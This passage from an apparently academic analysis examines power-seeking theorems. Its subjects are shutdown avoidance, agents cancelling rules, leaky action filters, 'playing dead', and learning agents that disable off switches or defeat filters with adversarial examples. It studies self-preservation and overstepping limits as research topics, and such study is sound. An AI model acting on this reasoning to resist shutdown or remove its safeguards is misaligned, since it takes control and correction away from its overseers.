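However, the states outside need the same treatment. If they are nine rooms in one building and the agent's goal does not depend on which room it is in, there is one kind of outcome outside and one inside, and each is best half the time. To recover the original 10%, the defender must show that goals depend on finer differences among outcomes outside than among outcomes inside.

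This is plausible for shutdown. Many goals concern things beyond the agent, such as what a factory produces or who wins an election. A running agent can influence these in many ways, while an agent in Dreamland cannot influence them at all, so an agent with such a goal ranks the outcomes outside but is indifferent between the states inside. This also weakens the other side of the dilemma, because Dreamland would attract only agents that care about their own internal activities, and designers could not count on having built such an agent. Designers would also have to make the confinement perfect, since Thorstad's example stipulates that nobody gets out.

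This is the best defence of the conclusion, but it depends on a premise about what goals usually concern, which nobody can derive from a graph. Thorstad is therefore right that the number of states does not by itself support the conclusion. The same problem arises with restrictions, because a rule that closes off part of an environment removes one outcome or thousands, depending on how finely the modeller has divided that part.

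### Shutdown that might not last

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) also represents shutdown as a set of states, called *safe states*, which the agent can never leave once it has entered. The modeller decides which states belong to the set. It might include states in which the agent has switched itself off or has handed control to people for the rest of the run, but exclude cases in which the agent created helpers on other machines beforehand.

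Gunter and colleagues start with an agent known to shut down and, instead of counting reward functions, ask whether it would still shut down after a small change in its environment. Krakovna and Kramar consider a much more drastic change, in which the agent cannot reach any of the states it saw in training.

Gunter and colleagues use a *bisimulation distance* to measure how much an environment has changed. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Suppose that every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. This holds only if the safe states in the new environment are *isolated*, meaning that no state outside the safe set is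 too close to a state inside it.

The same distance can measure how alike the states in Dreamland are. If they all have the same reward, the distance between any two of them is 0, and a modeller can merge them into one self-loop state without changing any values. But a count over all reward functions would require the modeller to decide which states to merge before the rewards are fixed, and the modeller cannot use the distance for that because it depends on the rewards.

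The stability result is limited because it requires a known reward function and may permit only an extremely small change. Eventually reaching a safe state is also a weak standard. Gunter and colleagues point out that a designer could make any environment meet it by adding a 1/N chance of shutdown at every step, and that an agent might resist shutdown for some time before giving in.

A separate result covers agents with a fixed policy, such as language models, whatever reward they might be maximising. The states are the model's numerical representations of its inputs, together with facts about the world that it does not receive. Small changes to the environment can reduce the probability of reaching a safe state at a rate of at most |S| × k(1 + k), where |S| is the number of safe states, k is 1/(1 − λ), and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions among the states from which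 the agent might still reach safety. λ is close to 1 if the agent tends to stay in those states for a long time.

With λ = 0.9 and one safe state, the limit is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability by at most 0.11, if 0.001 is small enough for the result to apply. If the modeller writes the same shutdown as 91 states, the limit is 91 times as large. As in Dreamland, the figure depends on how the modeller describes the situation.

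Gunter and colleagues show that the stability result for near-optimal agents fails without isolation. They start with an environment in which shutdown is a terminal state worth 0, then add a state that closely resembles it and redirect every route that led to shutdown to the new state. There, one action earns a tiny reward δ and has a probability δ of returning the agent to the rest of the environment. With δ = 0.001, the agent stays for 1,000 steps on average before it returns. The new environment can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet the agent never reaches a safe state.

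They call this *playing dead*, after similar behaviour by digital organisms in evolution experiments, and suggest that one could describe it as deceptive. In their construction, though, the agent's off switch no longer works properly and the agent has no route to real shutdown, so it has not chosen to imitate shutdown instead of actually shutting down.

An optimal agent does have a preference if it can reach both states. Suppose γ is 0.9, real shutdown is worth 0, and the imitation offers a 1% chance of return at each step. Even without the tiny reward, the imitation is worth about 8% of the value of being active again. If that value is positive, an optimal agent that would otherwise have shut down would choose the imitation instead.

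A pause followed by a restart has almost the same form as playing dead. The robot eventually leaves the paused state, so that state is not terminal and cannot belong to the safe set. The difference is that an operator ends the pause whatever the robot does, while an agent that plays dead has an action that may get it out. If the paused state is worth about as much as shutdown, a very long pause is also close to shutdown in bisimulation distance, and the stability result may no longer apply.

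Corollary 6.14 does not apply to a pause either. After a pause of any finite length, every long-run option that was open before is open again, so an agent that maximises average reward is indifferent to being paused under every reward function.

A temporary pause matters to an agent that discounts the future. Suppose the agent can go straight to the best of nine end states, or first spend five steps in a paused state with its own reward. It gains from the pause only if the paused state has a higher reward than all nine end states, which is true of 1 reward function in 10 if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. The share is the same for permanent shutdown with a reward at every step, but much less is at stake in the pause, because five steps carry only 41% of the total weight of the future at γ = 0.9 and about 5% at γ = 0.99. Counting reward functions shows which choice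 is better but not by how much, so an agent could prefer to avoid a pause under nine-tenths of reward functions and still have very little reason to put effort into preventing it.

Gunter and colleagues mention another way to model human intervention. The agent enters a shutdown or override state, which ends the run, and people then decide what happens next and may start a new run. In this model, a paused agent has reached a terminal state, even if the same machine is running again the next day. This fits if the agent's goal covers only the current run. If the goal also covers what happens after the restart, a pause is a delay, and the agent's reasons to resist depend on how long the delay lasts and what the operators change in the meantime.

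## When removing a restriction counts as gaining options

Shutdown is a state on the graph, so we can use the theorems to compare it with other states. A restriction that always holds is not a state. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor and can settle permanently in any of ten rooms, except that a rule keeps it out of room 10. If the rule never lapses, the modeller draws no arrow into room 10, just as if a wall blocked the way.

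Turner and colleagues keep the transition function fixed, so the robot with the rule and the robot without it are in two different MDPs. With independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, POWER in the corridor is 0.900 with the rule (the average maximum of nine draws) and 0.909 without it (the average maximum of ten). A modeller could draw the two graphs as one MDP with two unconnected halves. Proposition 6.6 applies to any two states, so the corridor without the rule would have at least as much POWER as the corridor with it for most reward distributions. But the robot can't move between the halves, so it never chooses between them, and the comparison doesn't predict what it will do.

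### The restriction variable

To ask whether the robot would remove the rule, the modeller has to make the rule part of the state. A *restriction variable* records whether the rule is in force, so "in room 3 with the rule on" and "in room 3 with the rule off" become two states. The transition function still doesn't change, and under it the robot can enter room 10 only when the rule is off.

Some action must also change the variable. In this version the robot passes a control panel once, on its way to the corridor, and either choice at the panel takes one step.

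| State | What the robot can do there |
|---|---|
| Panel | Keep the rule, or cancel it |
| Corridor, rule on | Settle in any of rooms 1 to 9 |
| Corridor, rule off | Settle in any of rooms 1 to 10 |
| Any room | Remain |

If the model leaves out the panel, the robot has no reason to cancel the rule under any reward function, but only because the modeller gave it no way to do so. An engineer who believes that a safeguard is impossible to disable will draw the graph without the panel, and the reassuring result will depend entirely on that belief.

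### What must be true before the theorems apply

The agent must be able to change the variable. If only an operator can lift the restriction, this condition fails unless the agent can influence the operator. In that case, the modeller has to include attempts to persuade the operator among the agent's actions.

The restriction must also remove an option that is strictly best under some reward function, not just a dominated one. If two buttons open the same door, a rule against pressing one of them leaves every visit distribution available. A rule that only stops the robot from alternating between two rooms, when it could equally well stay in either, removes a dominated option. Cancelling either rule would never be strictly better than keeping it.

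Finally, keeping the restriction must not lead back to the same choice. Proposition 6.9, the result on pairs of actions, requires this.

The robot at the panel meets all three conditions. Swapping each "rule on" state with its "rule off" twin turns every option available after keeping the rule into one available after cancelling it. Cancelling the rule also gives the robot an extra option, settling in room 10. So for most reward functions, in the technical sense, cancelling the rule is optimal and leads to more POWER.

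The claim about optimality also depends on the condition that there is no third route. Suppose the robot could ask its operator to cancel the rule, and the operator sometimes agreed. Asking would then be another route to the free corridor, so the proposition would no longer show that cancelling the rule at the panel is optimal for most reward functions. If the operator always agreed at once, asking and cancelling would have identical effects and would count as the same action under the theorem. In either case, the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to disable a safeguard without permission when it could get permission instead.

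### How many reward functions favour removal

Whether removing the rule counts as gaining an option depends on whether the robot's rewards depend on the restriction variable. If they don't, room 3 is worth the same with the rule on or off. The robot then gains from cancelling the rule only when room 10 has the highest reward of the ten, which is true of 10% of reward functions. For the other 90%, the room with the highest reward is already open, so cancelling makes no difference. Cancelling is never worse, because a robot without the rule can still stay out of room 10.

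This satisfies the definition of "most reward functions" if the modeller shuffles rewards among the ten rooms and keeps each room's two versions together. A tenth of the arrangements favour cancelling the restriction, none favour keeping it, and ties do not count. "Most reward functions favour removing the restriction" is therefore true under this definition, even though nine-tenths of the arrangements provide no reason to remove it.

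Turner and colleagues' own shuffles move the reward of every state separately, so room 3 can be worth 0.9 with the rule on and 0.2 with it off. The robot can settle in any of nineteen states, nine with the rule on and ten with it off. If their rewards are independent and γ is close to 1, each state is equally likely to be the best, so cancelling the rule is better for 10/19 of reward functions, or about 53%. Keeping the rule is strictly better for the other 47%, because their highest reward is for being in a room while the rule is on.

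The theorem's majority holds here, but it rests on a strange population of goals, in which room 3's value with the rule on is independent of its value with the rule off. An agent could care whether a rule is in force, especially if its developers trained it to, but complete independence is much harder to believe. A robot that wants boxes stacked in room 3 will usually want them there whether or not the rule is in force. For such goals, the 10% is the better figure.

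By comparison, 90% of reward functions favoured avoiding shutdown when it was one of ten end states. The share that favour removing a rule can also reach 90% if the rule blocks enough options. The table assumes that rewards don't depend on the restriction variable. POWER with the rule off is 0.909 throughout.

| Rooms the rule blocks | POWER with the rule on | Cancelling is strictly better |
|---|---|---|
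| 1 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.833 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.500 | 90% |

A rule that leaves only one room open is as bad for the robot as shutdown, which confines it to a single off state, and both figures in the last row match those for shutdown. In this respect shutdown is the limiting case of a restriction, and the shutdown result applies only weakly to a rule that blocks few options.

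The gains behind the small gap in POWER in the first row are also uneven. The 10% of robots that want room 10 gain 0.091 per step on average from cancelling, and the rest gain nothing, so the average gain over all robots is 0.009.

### A restriction the agent could remove tomorrow

Most safeguards stay in place, unlike the panel, which appears only once. An agent that could disable a safeguard today could probably also disable it tomorrow. Keeping the safeguard therefore leads back to the same choice, so the last of the three conditions fails.

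The proof of Proposition 6.9 shows why this matters. Under the theorems' fixed policies, "keep the rule at the panel" means keeping it on every visit, for ever. But the POWER of the state that follows depends on every policy available from there, including those that cancel the rule on the next visit. This difference is relevant only if the robot returns to the panel. In that case, keeping the rule for ever may leave few options even though keeping it today leaves many, so a comparison that uses the smaller set proves nothing about the larger one.

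If cancelling is permanent, the options after cancelling also no longer contain a copy of the options after keeping the rule. Both sets begin at the panel, so any relabelling that matches them must leave the panel in place. A robot that keeps the rule and returns visits the panel at least twice, while one that cancels visits it once, and relabelling the other states doesn't change these counts.

A modeller who added the date to the state to preserve the result would reverse the comparison instead. Today's panel and tomorrow's would be different states, so the robot would never return to exactly the same choice. With separate rewards for the nineteen places, keeping the rule today leaves all nineteen open, since the robot can still cancel tomorrow, whereas cancelling for good leaves ten. For γ close to 1, POWER is 0.950 after keeping and 0.909 after cancelling. A robot that maximises average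 reward loses nothing by putting off cancelling, just as it loses nothing by putting off pressing its off switch, so keeping the rule today is optimal under every reward function. Being able to wait therefore favours keeping the safeguard, at least until the last day on which the panel works.

A robot that discounts the future loses something by waiting. Turner and colleagues bound this loss in Proposition 5.5. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

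Suppose the corridor has a switch that turns the rule on and off. With the rule on, the robot can spend one step turning it off, earn at least b in that step, and then do whatever a free robot could do. Therefore

**POWER(on) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ × POWER(off)**

Subtracting both sides from POWER(off) shows that being free of the rule raises POWER by at most (1 − γ) × (POWER(off) − b). POWER cannot exceed the highest possible reward c, so the increase is at most (1 − γ) × (c − b). This half of the proof uses only the move from "on" to "off", so the same limit applies if the robot can cancel the rule but never restore it.

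The bound matters mainly for severe restrictions. A permanent rule that blocks one room reduces POWER by only 0.009, but a permanent rule that leaves just one room open reduces it from 0.909 to 0.500. If the robot can lift the more severe rule in one step, its POWER is within 0.01 of a free robot's. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that if removal takes *k* steps and is certain to succeed, the gap is at most 1 − γ^*k*. At γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.10 for ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred, which is too loose to rule out much.

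The 0.01 bound is the loss from one step's delay, because POWER measures what the best policy can achieve, and the best policy removes the restriction whenever doing so is beneficial. It therefore doesn't imply that the agent has almost no reason to remove the restriction. A robot that wants room 10 and never cancels the rule keeps losing 0.091 per step on average.

The argument from POWER has a gap. If an agent can easily lift a restriction, the restriction hardly lowers its POWER, and if it cannot lift the restriction, removal is not among its choices. The theorems fit best between these cases, when the agent has one brief opportunity to lift the restriction. For example, a configuration error might let an agent switch off a filter until an administrator corrects the error.

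### When removal has a price

So far, cancelling the rule has not reduced the robot's reward. Suppose it instead lowers the reward by 0.05 in every later step, perhaps because the robot must maintain a workaround. If rewards ignore the restriction variable, cancelling is then better only when room 10's reward exceeds the highest reward among the other nine rooms by more than 0.05. The share of reward functions that favour cancelling falls from 10% to 6%. If avoiding shutdown carries the same penalty, the share that favour avoiding it falls from 90% to 85%.

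| Choice | No cost | Cost of 0.05 per step | Cost at which the two sides are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the rule, rewards ignore the variable | 10% | 6% | None: any cost puts keeping ahead |
| Cancel the rule, separate rewards | 53% | 32% | About 0.005 |
| Avoid shutdown | 90% | 85% | About 0.4 |

The last column shows the difference most clearly. When rewards ignore the variable, 10% favor cancelling the rule, none favor keeping it, and the other 90% are indifferent. Any penalty for cancelling would make the indifferent 90% favor keeping the rule. So would an extra step of delay, unless the robot preferred to spend that step in the corridor. With separate rewards, a penalty of about half a per cent of the reward range is enough to eliminate the lead for cancelling. Shutdown avoidance keeps its majority until the penalty reaches about 40% of the range.

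A one-time penalty matters less. At γ = 0.99, a single penalty of 5, five times the largest reward available in one step, is equivalent to a penalty of 0.05 at every step. As γ approaches 1, any fixed one-time penalty becomes negligible, so results for average reward overstate how readily an agent would accept such a penalty to be free of a restriction.

Thorstad asks more generally whether gaining something useful is worth what an agent must give up for it. In stating *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that certain means serve almost any goal, the philosopher Nick Bostrom moves from "this would help achieve many goals" to "many agents will pursue this". Thorstad distinguishes the two claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

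In the example with ten rooms, considerations of this kind reduce the value of cancelling. A reduction equal to the average gain of 0.091 per step would stop about three-fifths of the robots that want room 10 from cancelling. Whether a real agent's other values weigh that much depends on the agent and can't be determined from the graph.

### Power as a set of lotteries

The percentages above depend on whether the modeller gives each room one reward or two. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares options in a way that makes this decision explicit. Tarsney replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree, in which the agent makes choices, chance determines some branches, and every path ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility, so there are no rewards along the way and no discount rate.

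A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice it might face. Each strategy yields a *lottery*, an assignment of a probability to each outcome. The agent's power in a given position depends on the whole set of lotteries it could bring about from there.

Tarsney represents ignorance about goals by drawing the agent's utility function at random. He doesn't choose a particular distribution, but requires three things of it:

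- Swapping utilities between outcomes leaves their probability unchanged.
- The distribution gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
- The agent has no chance of being indifferent among all outcomes.

If two choices have equal expected utility, the agent picks one at random. Tarsney defines four ways position A can give more power than position B, and proves how a random agent would choose between the two positions.

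| Relation | A gives more power than B if | The random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | With a higher probability than B |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, with room to improve on them in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A's set strictly includes B's after some relabelling of outcomes | With at least the same probability as B |
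| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set after some relabelling | With a higher probability than B |

Relabelling works here as it does in Turner and colleagues' definition of a copy, and it has a weakness that Tarsney illustrates with three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, which are equally likely, and the additional lottery never changes which way it goes.

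The rule about room 10 needs no relabelling if the outcomes are the ten rooms. Cancelling it gives more power by inclusion, because an unrestricted robot can bring about every lottery that a restricted one can. A random agent cancels with probability 55%, because the 10% of agents that want room 10 all cancel, as do half of the 90% that are indifferent. Tarsney's result is correct, but 45 percentage points come from breaking ties at random and would disappear if cancelling had any downside.

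If every restricted option lies in the interior of the unrestricted set, every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes has a reason to remove the restriction. Suppose that, instead of blocking room 10, the restriction makes the robot clumsy, so that it ends up in the room it chose 91% of the time and in each of the other nine rooms 1% of the time. Any robot that prefers some rooms to others would remove this restriction, even at a small enough loss or risk. With independent uniform utilities, almost all robots would still remove it if doing so lowered their utility by 0.01, whereas only 9% would accept that loss to unblock room 10. A narrow prohibition therefore gives fewer agents a reason to remove it than a general impairment does, even though the impairment leaves every room within reach.

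### Why inclusion suits a costless restriction

Tarsney's account of survival also rests on inclusion. An agent that no longer exists can only "do nothing", which results in a single lottery over outcomes. Had it survived, it could have produced the same lottery by remaining idle. A surviving agent therefore has every option it would have if it died, and usually more. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Tarsney does not assign death a separate reward that could turn out to be the highest.

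He acknowledges that this is somewhat idealised, since an idle machine still uses electricity and people may behave differently because it is running. The corresponding assumption about a restriction can be easier to accept, because once the rule is gone, the robot can reproduce its earlier behaviour exactly by staying out of room 10. Tarsney treats free information similarly, since an agent that learns something can always act as though it had not.

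Inclusion also holds when the method of removal is unreliable. If an attempt to cancel the rule works 70% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, the robot can still reach any of rooms 1 to 9 with certainty, and it gains a 70% chance of reaching room 10. Under Turner and colleagues' approach, with separate rewards for the two versions of each room, the options after the attempt contain no copy of the options after keeping the rule, for the same reason that the two chutes contained no copy of the off switch.

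The direction of the comparison also does not depend on how finely the modeller divides the rooms, as long as the division is the same with the rule on and off. The 53% from separate rewards is as sensitive to the division as the figures for Dreamland. Dividing only the "rule on" rooms into 91 places would lower it to about 10%. Even with inclusion, however, the size of the incentive depends on the division. If room 10 consists of 91 places with independent utilities and the other rooms remain whole, 91% of agents will want something in room 10.

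The relation holds only if removing the restriction opens more choices and doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. It fails if removal uses up resources, or if an operator detects the removal and retrains the agent. It also fails if the agent cares about having broken a rule, because "room 3, with the rule intact" and "room 3, having cancelled the rule" are then different outcomes. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it. That assumption restores something like the even-handed draw behind the 53%, but it is hard to maintain for an agent whose developers have trained it to respect the restriction.

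Another philosopher, Gallow, objects that if power means an ability with no drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, which is uninteresting. Tarsney responds that his results also identify agents that would accept losses or risks for more power. He concedes that inclusion and interiority are very demanding, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Removing a restriction without drawbacks comes closer to meeting these demands than most choices do. But Gallow's objection still has force, because nearly all the difficulty is in showing that removal has no drawbacks, and once that is shown, it is no surprise that removal cannot hurt.

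### Comparing one restriction with another

Inclusion cannot rank every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can do so while also predicting what a random agent will choose. His proof translates directly into a choice between two safeguards. Suppose there are ten outcomes and an agent can lift only one of the safeguards:

- Lifting the first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, with the other nine equally likely.
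- Lifting the second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, with the other nine at 1/12 each.

An "easy to please" agent assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the rest. Lifting the first safeguard lets it rule out the bad outcome and get 1, while lifting the second only makes a good outcome more likely and gets it 11/12, so it lifts the first. A "hard to please" agent assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. It gets 1/9 from lifting the first safeguard and 1/4 from lifting the second, so it lifts the second. Tarsney's assumptions allow a population made up almost entirely of either kind. Any complete ranking must place one of the two positions at least as high as the other, so it will be wrong about one of the populations.

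POWER avoids this problem only because Turner and colleagues compute it for a chosen distribution of reward functions. Someone who reports that one safeguard reduces an agent's POWER more than another does has therefore already assumed something about which goals agents are likely to have.

Tarsney makes an exception for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects such power to tempt most agents unless seeking it would require a large sacrifice or their prospects without it are already very good. In the example with ten rooms, cancelling the rule gives the robot absolute power over where it settles. But its prospects under the rule are already very good. It can expect 0.900 out of a possible 0.909, and under nine-tenths of reward functions it has no reason to cancel.

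## Action filters and permission systems

The rule about room 10 closed off a place. A software filter usually works on actions instead. The agent proposes an action, a check tests it, and if the action fails the check, something else happens. There are four possibilities:

- Deletion: the agent cannot choose the action at all, as when a menu stops listing it.
- No effect: the agent tries the action and stays where it was.
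- Substitution: a different action takes effect.
- Termination: the attempt ends the run.

In an MDP, an action filter or permission system is a change to the transition function. Turner and colleagues use the same set of actions in every state, so a modeller cannot delete an action from only one state. Instead, the modeller gives the blocked action the same effect as an action that is still allowed there. This works because actions with identical effects count as one action in the theorems.

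Suppose a robot at a junction must enter room A or room B and stay there, and a filter blocks the action "enter B". The table assumes independent uniform rewards, and the POWER figures hold at every discount rate.

| Filter's response to "enter B" | What now happens | Where the robot can settle | POWER at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Enters B | A or B | 2/3 |
| Deletion | Same as "enter A" | A | 1/2 |
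| No effect | Stays at the junction | A or the junction | 2/3 |
| Substitution | Goes to a holding bay and remains | A or the bay | 2/3 |
| Termination | Goes to Off | A or Off | 2/3 |

Only deletion lowers POWER. In the other cases the robot loses room B but gains another place to settle, and with independent rewards the new place is as good a prospect as room B. Much of this gain comes from omitting options from the original model, since a real robot could probably have waited at the junction or switched itself off without the filter. If the modeller includes both options, POWER is 4/5 without the filter and 3/4 with deletion, no effect or termination. It remains 4/5 with substitution, if the robot can reach the bay only by triggering the filter. The modeller therefore has to give the unfiltered agent whatever options the filter's response would offer before asking whether the filter takes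 options away.

The choice of response matters more when the check makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly fails 1% of harmless actions, independently each time. If a failed action has no effect, the robot loses a step and tries again. If a failed action ends the run, the robot has only a 37% chance of completing 100 harmless actions. A filter that ends the run exposes every long plan to a risk of shutdown, so an agent may have a reason to remove it even if it has no interest in the actions the filter is meant to block.

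### Blocked routes and lost states

A filter on actions may leave other ways to reach the same place. For example, if a robot can get from a lobby to an archive by lift or by stairs, a filter that blocks only the lift still lets it reach the archive.

| State | What the robot can do there |
|---|---|
| Lobby | Remain, take the lift to Archive, or take the stairs to Landing |
| Landing | Go on to Archive |
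| Archive | Remain |

If a filter blocks the lift, the robot can still reach every state, but it loses the visit distribution in which it gets to the archive without passing through the landing. As with the corridor earlier, the extra step makes no difference to an agent that maximises average reward. The next table gives POWER in the lobby for a robot with γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards.

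| What the filter blocks | States the robot can no longer reach | POWER in the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.671 |
| Stairs | Landing | 0.667 |
| Lift | None | 0.659 |
| Lift and stairs | Landing and Archive | 0.500 |

Blocking the lift lowers POWER more than blocking the stairs does, although only blocking the stairs puts a state out of reach. Blocking both routes lowers POWER about fourteen times as much as blocking the lift alone.

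A third of reward functions favour removing the filter on the lift, because they give the archive the highest of the three rewards and the lift saves the robot a step on the landing. But none of them gains more than a tenth of the reward range, on the scale that POWER uses, and the gain disappears as γ approaches 1. A filter therefore acts like the rule about room 10 only if it closes every route to the place it protects. Graph theorists call a set of blocked steps that does this a *cut*. If several routes share no steps with one another, the filter needs at least one separate block for each.

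A designer who lists forbidden actions has to find all of these routes. A check on results, such as rejecting any action that would put the robot in the archive, covers them all, but it depends on correctly predicting what each action will do.

An agent has little reason to remove a leaky filter it can go around, but such a filter doesn't keep the agent out of an archive the operator wanted to protect. Training can also make an agent more likely to go around filters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents in one training run increasingly exploiting parts of their environment when their intended tools were unavailable, and that the agents sometimes received positive rewards for doing so.

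### When the state includes a log

The number of options that a filter removes also depends on what the state records. Turner and Ofer, who argued about the one-way street, disagreed about this too. Ofer pointed out that a modeller can take any MDP and add a log of the agent's past actions to the state. Two different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the graph becomes a tree. If the agent has the same number of actions everywhere, the future has the same shape from every state, and with independent rewards for each state POWER is equal everywhere. (An endless log would need infinitely many states, so applying the finite theorems would mean cutting it off at some point.)

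Ofer found it implausible that a log with no effect on anything else could remove the tendency to seek power. He also thought complex environments often contain something equivalent to a log, such as a security camera's recording.

Turner accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. In his view, power-seeking does disappear for most goals that can depend on the log, because a reward function can then favour any sequence of actions, for example by giving 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. The goals that people might want to give an agent are more structured. If the modeller carries the original reward functions over to the new model, those functions ignore the log and favour the same behaviour as before. Ofer preferred to give more weight to simple reward functions, expecting few of them to mention the log. Turner was not convinced that this would work, because many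 simple reward functions depend on past actions.

Turner also denied that the analyst is free to choose the states. He argued that once a designer has decided how to encode the agent's observations and actions, the environment determines the rest. Someone who says that Pac-Man's game-over screen is really an enormous number of different states is making a false claim about the encoding. Another commenter replied that the designer still has to choose the encoding. Turner's argument settles the question for an existing agent with a known encoding, but the commenter is right that the number of states depends on a design decision.

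Ofer granted one exception, for environments where an agent can lose its influence. There the graph cannot branch equally everywhere, and POWER will generally be higher in states where the agent keeps its influence. Shutdown is the obvious case. Turner made the related point that the security camera stops capturing an agent's choices once the agent is dead, whereas Ofer's log would have to keep recording them.

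Some filters don't fall under this exception. Suppose an agent proposes to pull a left or a right lever at each of ten steps, and a filter replaces every right pull with a left pull. Only the final state has a reward, and the rewards of different final states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The table shows how many final states the agent can reach and the average reward of the best one.

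| What the final state records | Without the filter | With the filter | Shut down at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposal, in order | 1,024 states, 0.999 | 1,024 states, 0.999 | 1 state, 0.5 |
| Every pull that took effect, in order | 1,024 states, 0.999 | 1 state, 0.5 | 1 state, 0.5 |
| The number of right pulls | 11 states, 0.917 | 1 state, 0.5 | 1 state, 0.5 |

If the log records blocked proposals, the filter takes nothing away from the agent by this measure, because the agent can still write any log. Shutdown takes away almost half the reward range, because an agent that has shut down makes no more proposals. The same filter looks as severe as shutdown if the state records only what happened to the levers.

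In practice, a filter may well keep a record of what it blocks, and a language model that reads an error message after a refusal has the attempt in its input. But an agent that wants the right lever pulled gains nothing from being able to write 1,024 different logs of failed attempts, because they all have the same reward under its goal. Counting states measures the agent's influence over whatever the state records, so the count is evidence about its reasons to remove a filter only if its goal concerns the same things.

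### Agents that learn under a filter

The agents considered so far know what the filter does. An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover this, and some learning algorithms do not account for the filter even after long training.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. This lowers the expected reward from a box outside to 0.5, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors, although its designer still wants it to fetch the boxes.

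Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. With some probability the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as "stop moving", and otherwise it follows its learned policy. They stress that this probability belongs to the agent and not to the environment. It is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, which is separate from the chance that somebody presses it. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

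A robot choosing between two rooms can fail this test. It earns 0.9 per step in the first room, where it starts and nobody interrupts it, and 1 per step in the second. In the second room, an operator interrupts it at least half the time, and it earns nothing during an interrupted step. At γ = 1/2, staying is worth 1.8 and moving would be worth 2 without interruptions, so a safely interruptible robot moves. With interruptions, moving is worth at most 1.75, so a robot that takes them into account stays in the first room.

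Whether interruptions affect what an agent learns depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the *best* next action, so the estimate doesn't change if an operator forces a worse action next. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the next action the agent actually takes, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa with a small change so that it updates its estimates using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

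Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the idea from interruptions to any rule that changes an agent's actions. Their *modified-action MDP* is an ordinary MDP with one extra ingredient, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. For a filter that allows only some actions, they define it as

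**P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if the filter allows a, and 0 otherwise**

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. If a policy proposes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter blocks the most likely one, the other two take effect with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The formula breaks down for a policy that always proposes the blocked action, because Z is then 0. Since Turner and colleagues work with policies that always take the same action in a given state, a modeller who wants to apply their theorems still has to choose among deletion, no effect, substitution and termination.

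Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can adapt to a filter. It can steer towards states where the filter restricts it less, for example by hiding from an overseer or disabling an off switch. It can also change the actions it proposes to pass the filter. They cite an experiment in which an agent defeated a learned filter by learning to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a trained model.

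The environment used to compare the algorithms lets an agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. One time in ten, the environment sends the agent to the option it did not choose. "Virtual" Sarsa updates with the action its policy would choose, and "empirical" Sarsa updates with the action that took effect. Evolution strategies, the last algorithm in the table, vary a whole policy and keep the changes that raise total reward. The average rewards follow from the payoffs, and the last column comes from a separate test in which a supervisor may stop the agent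 unless it first disables its off switch.

| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes |

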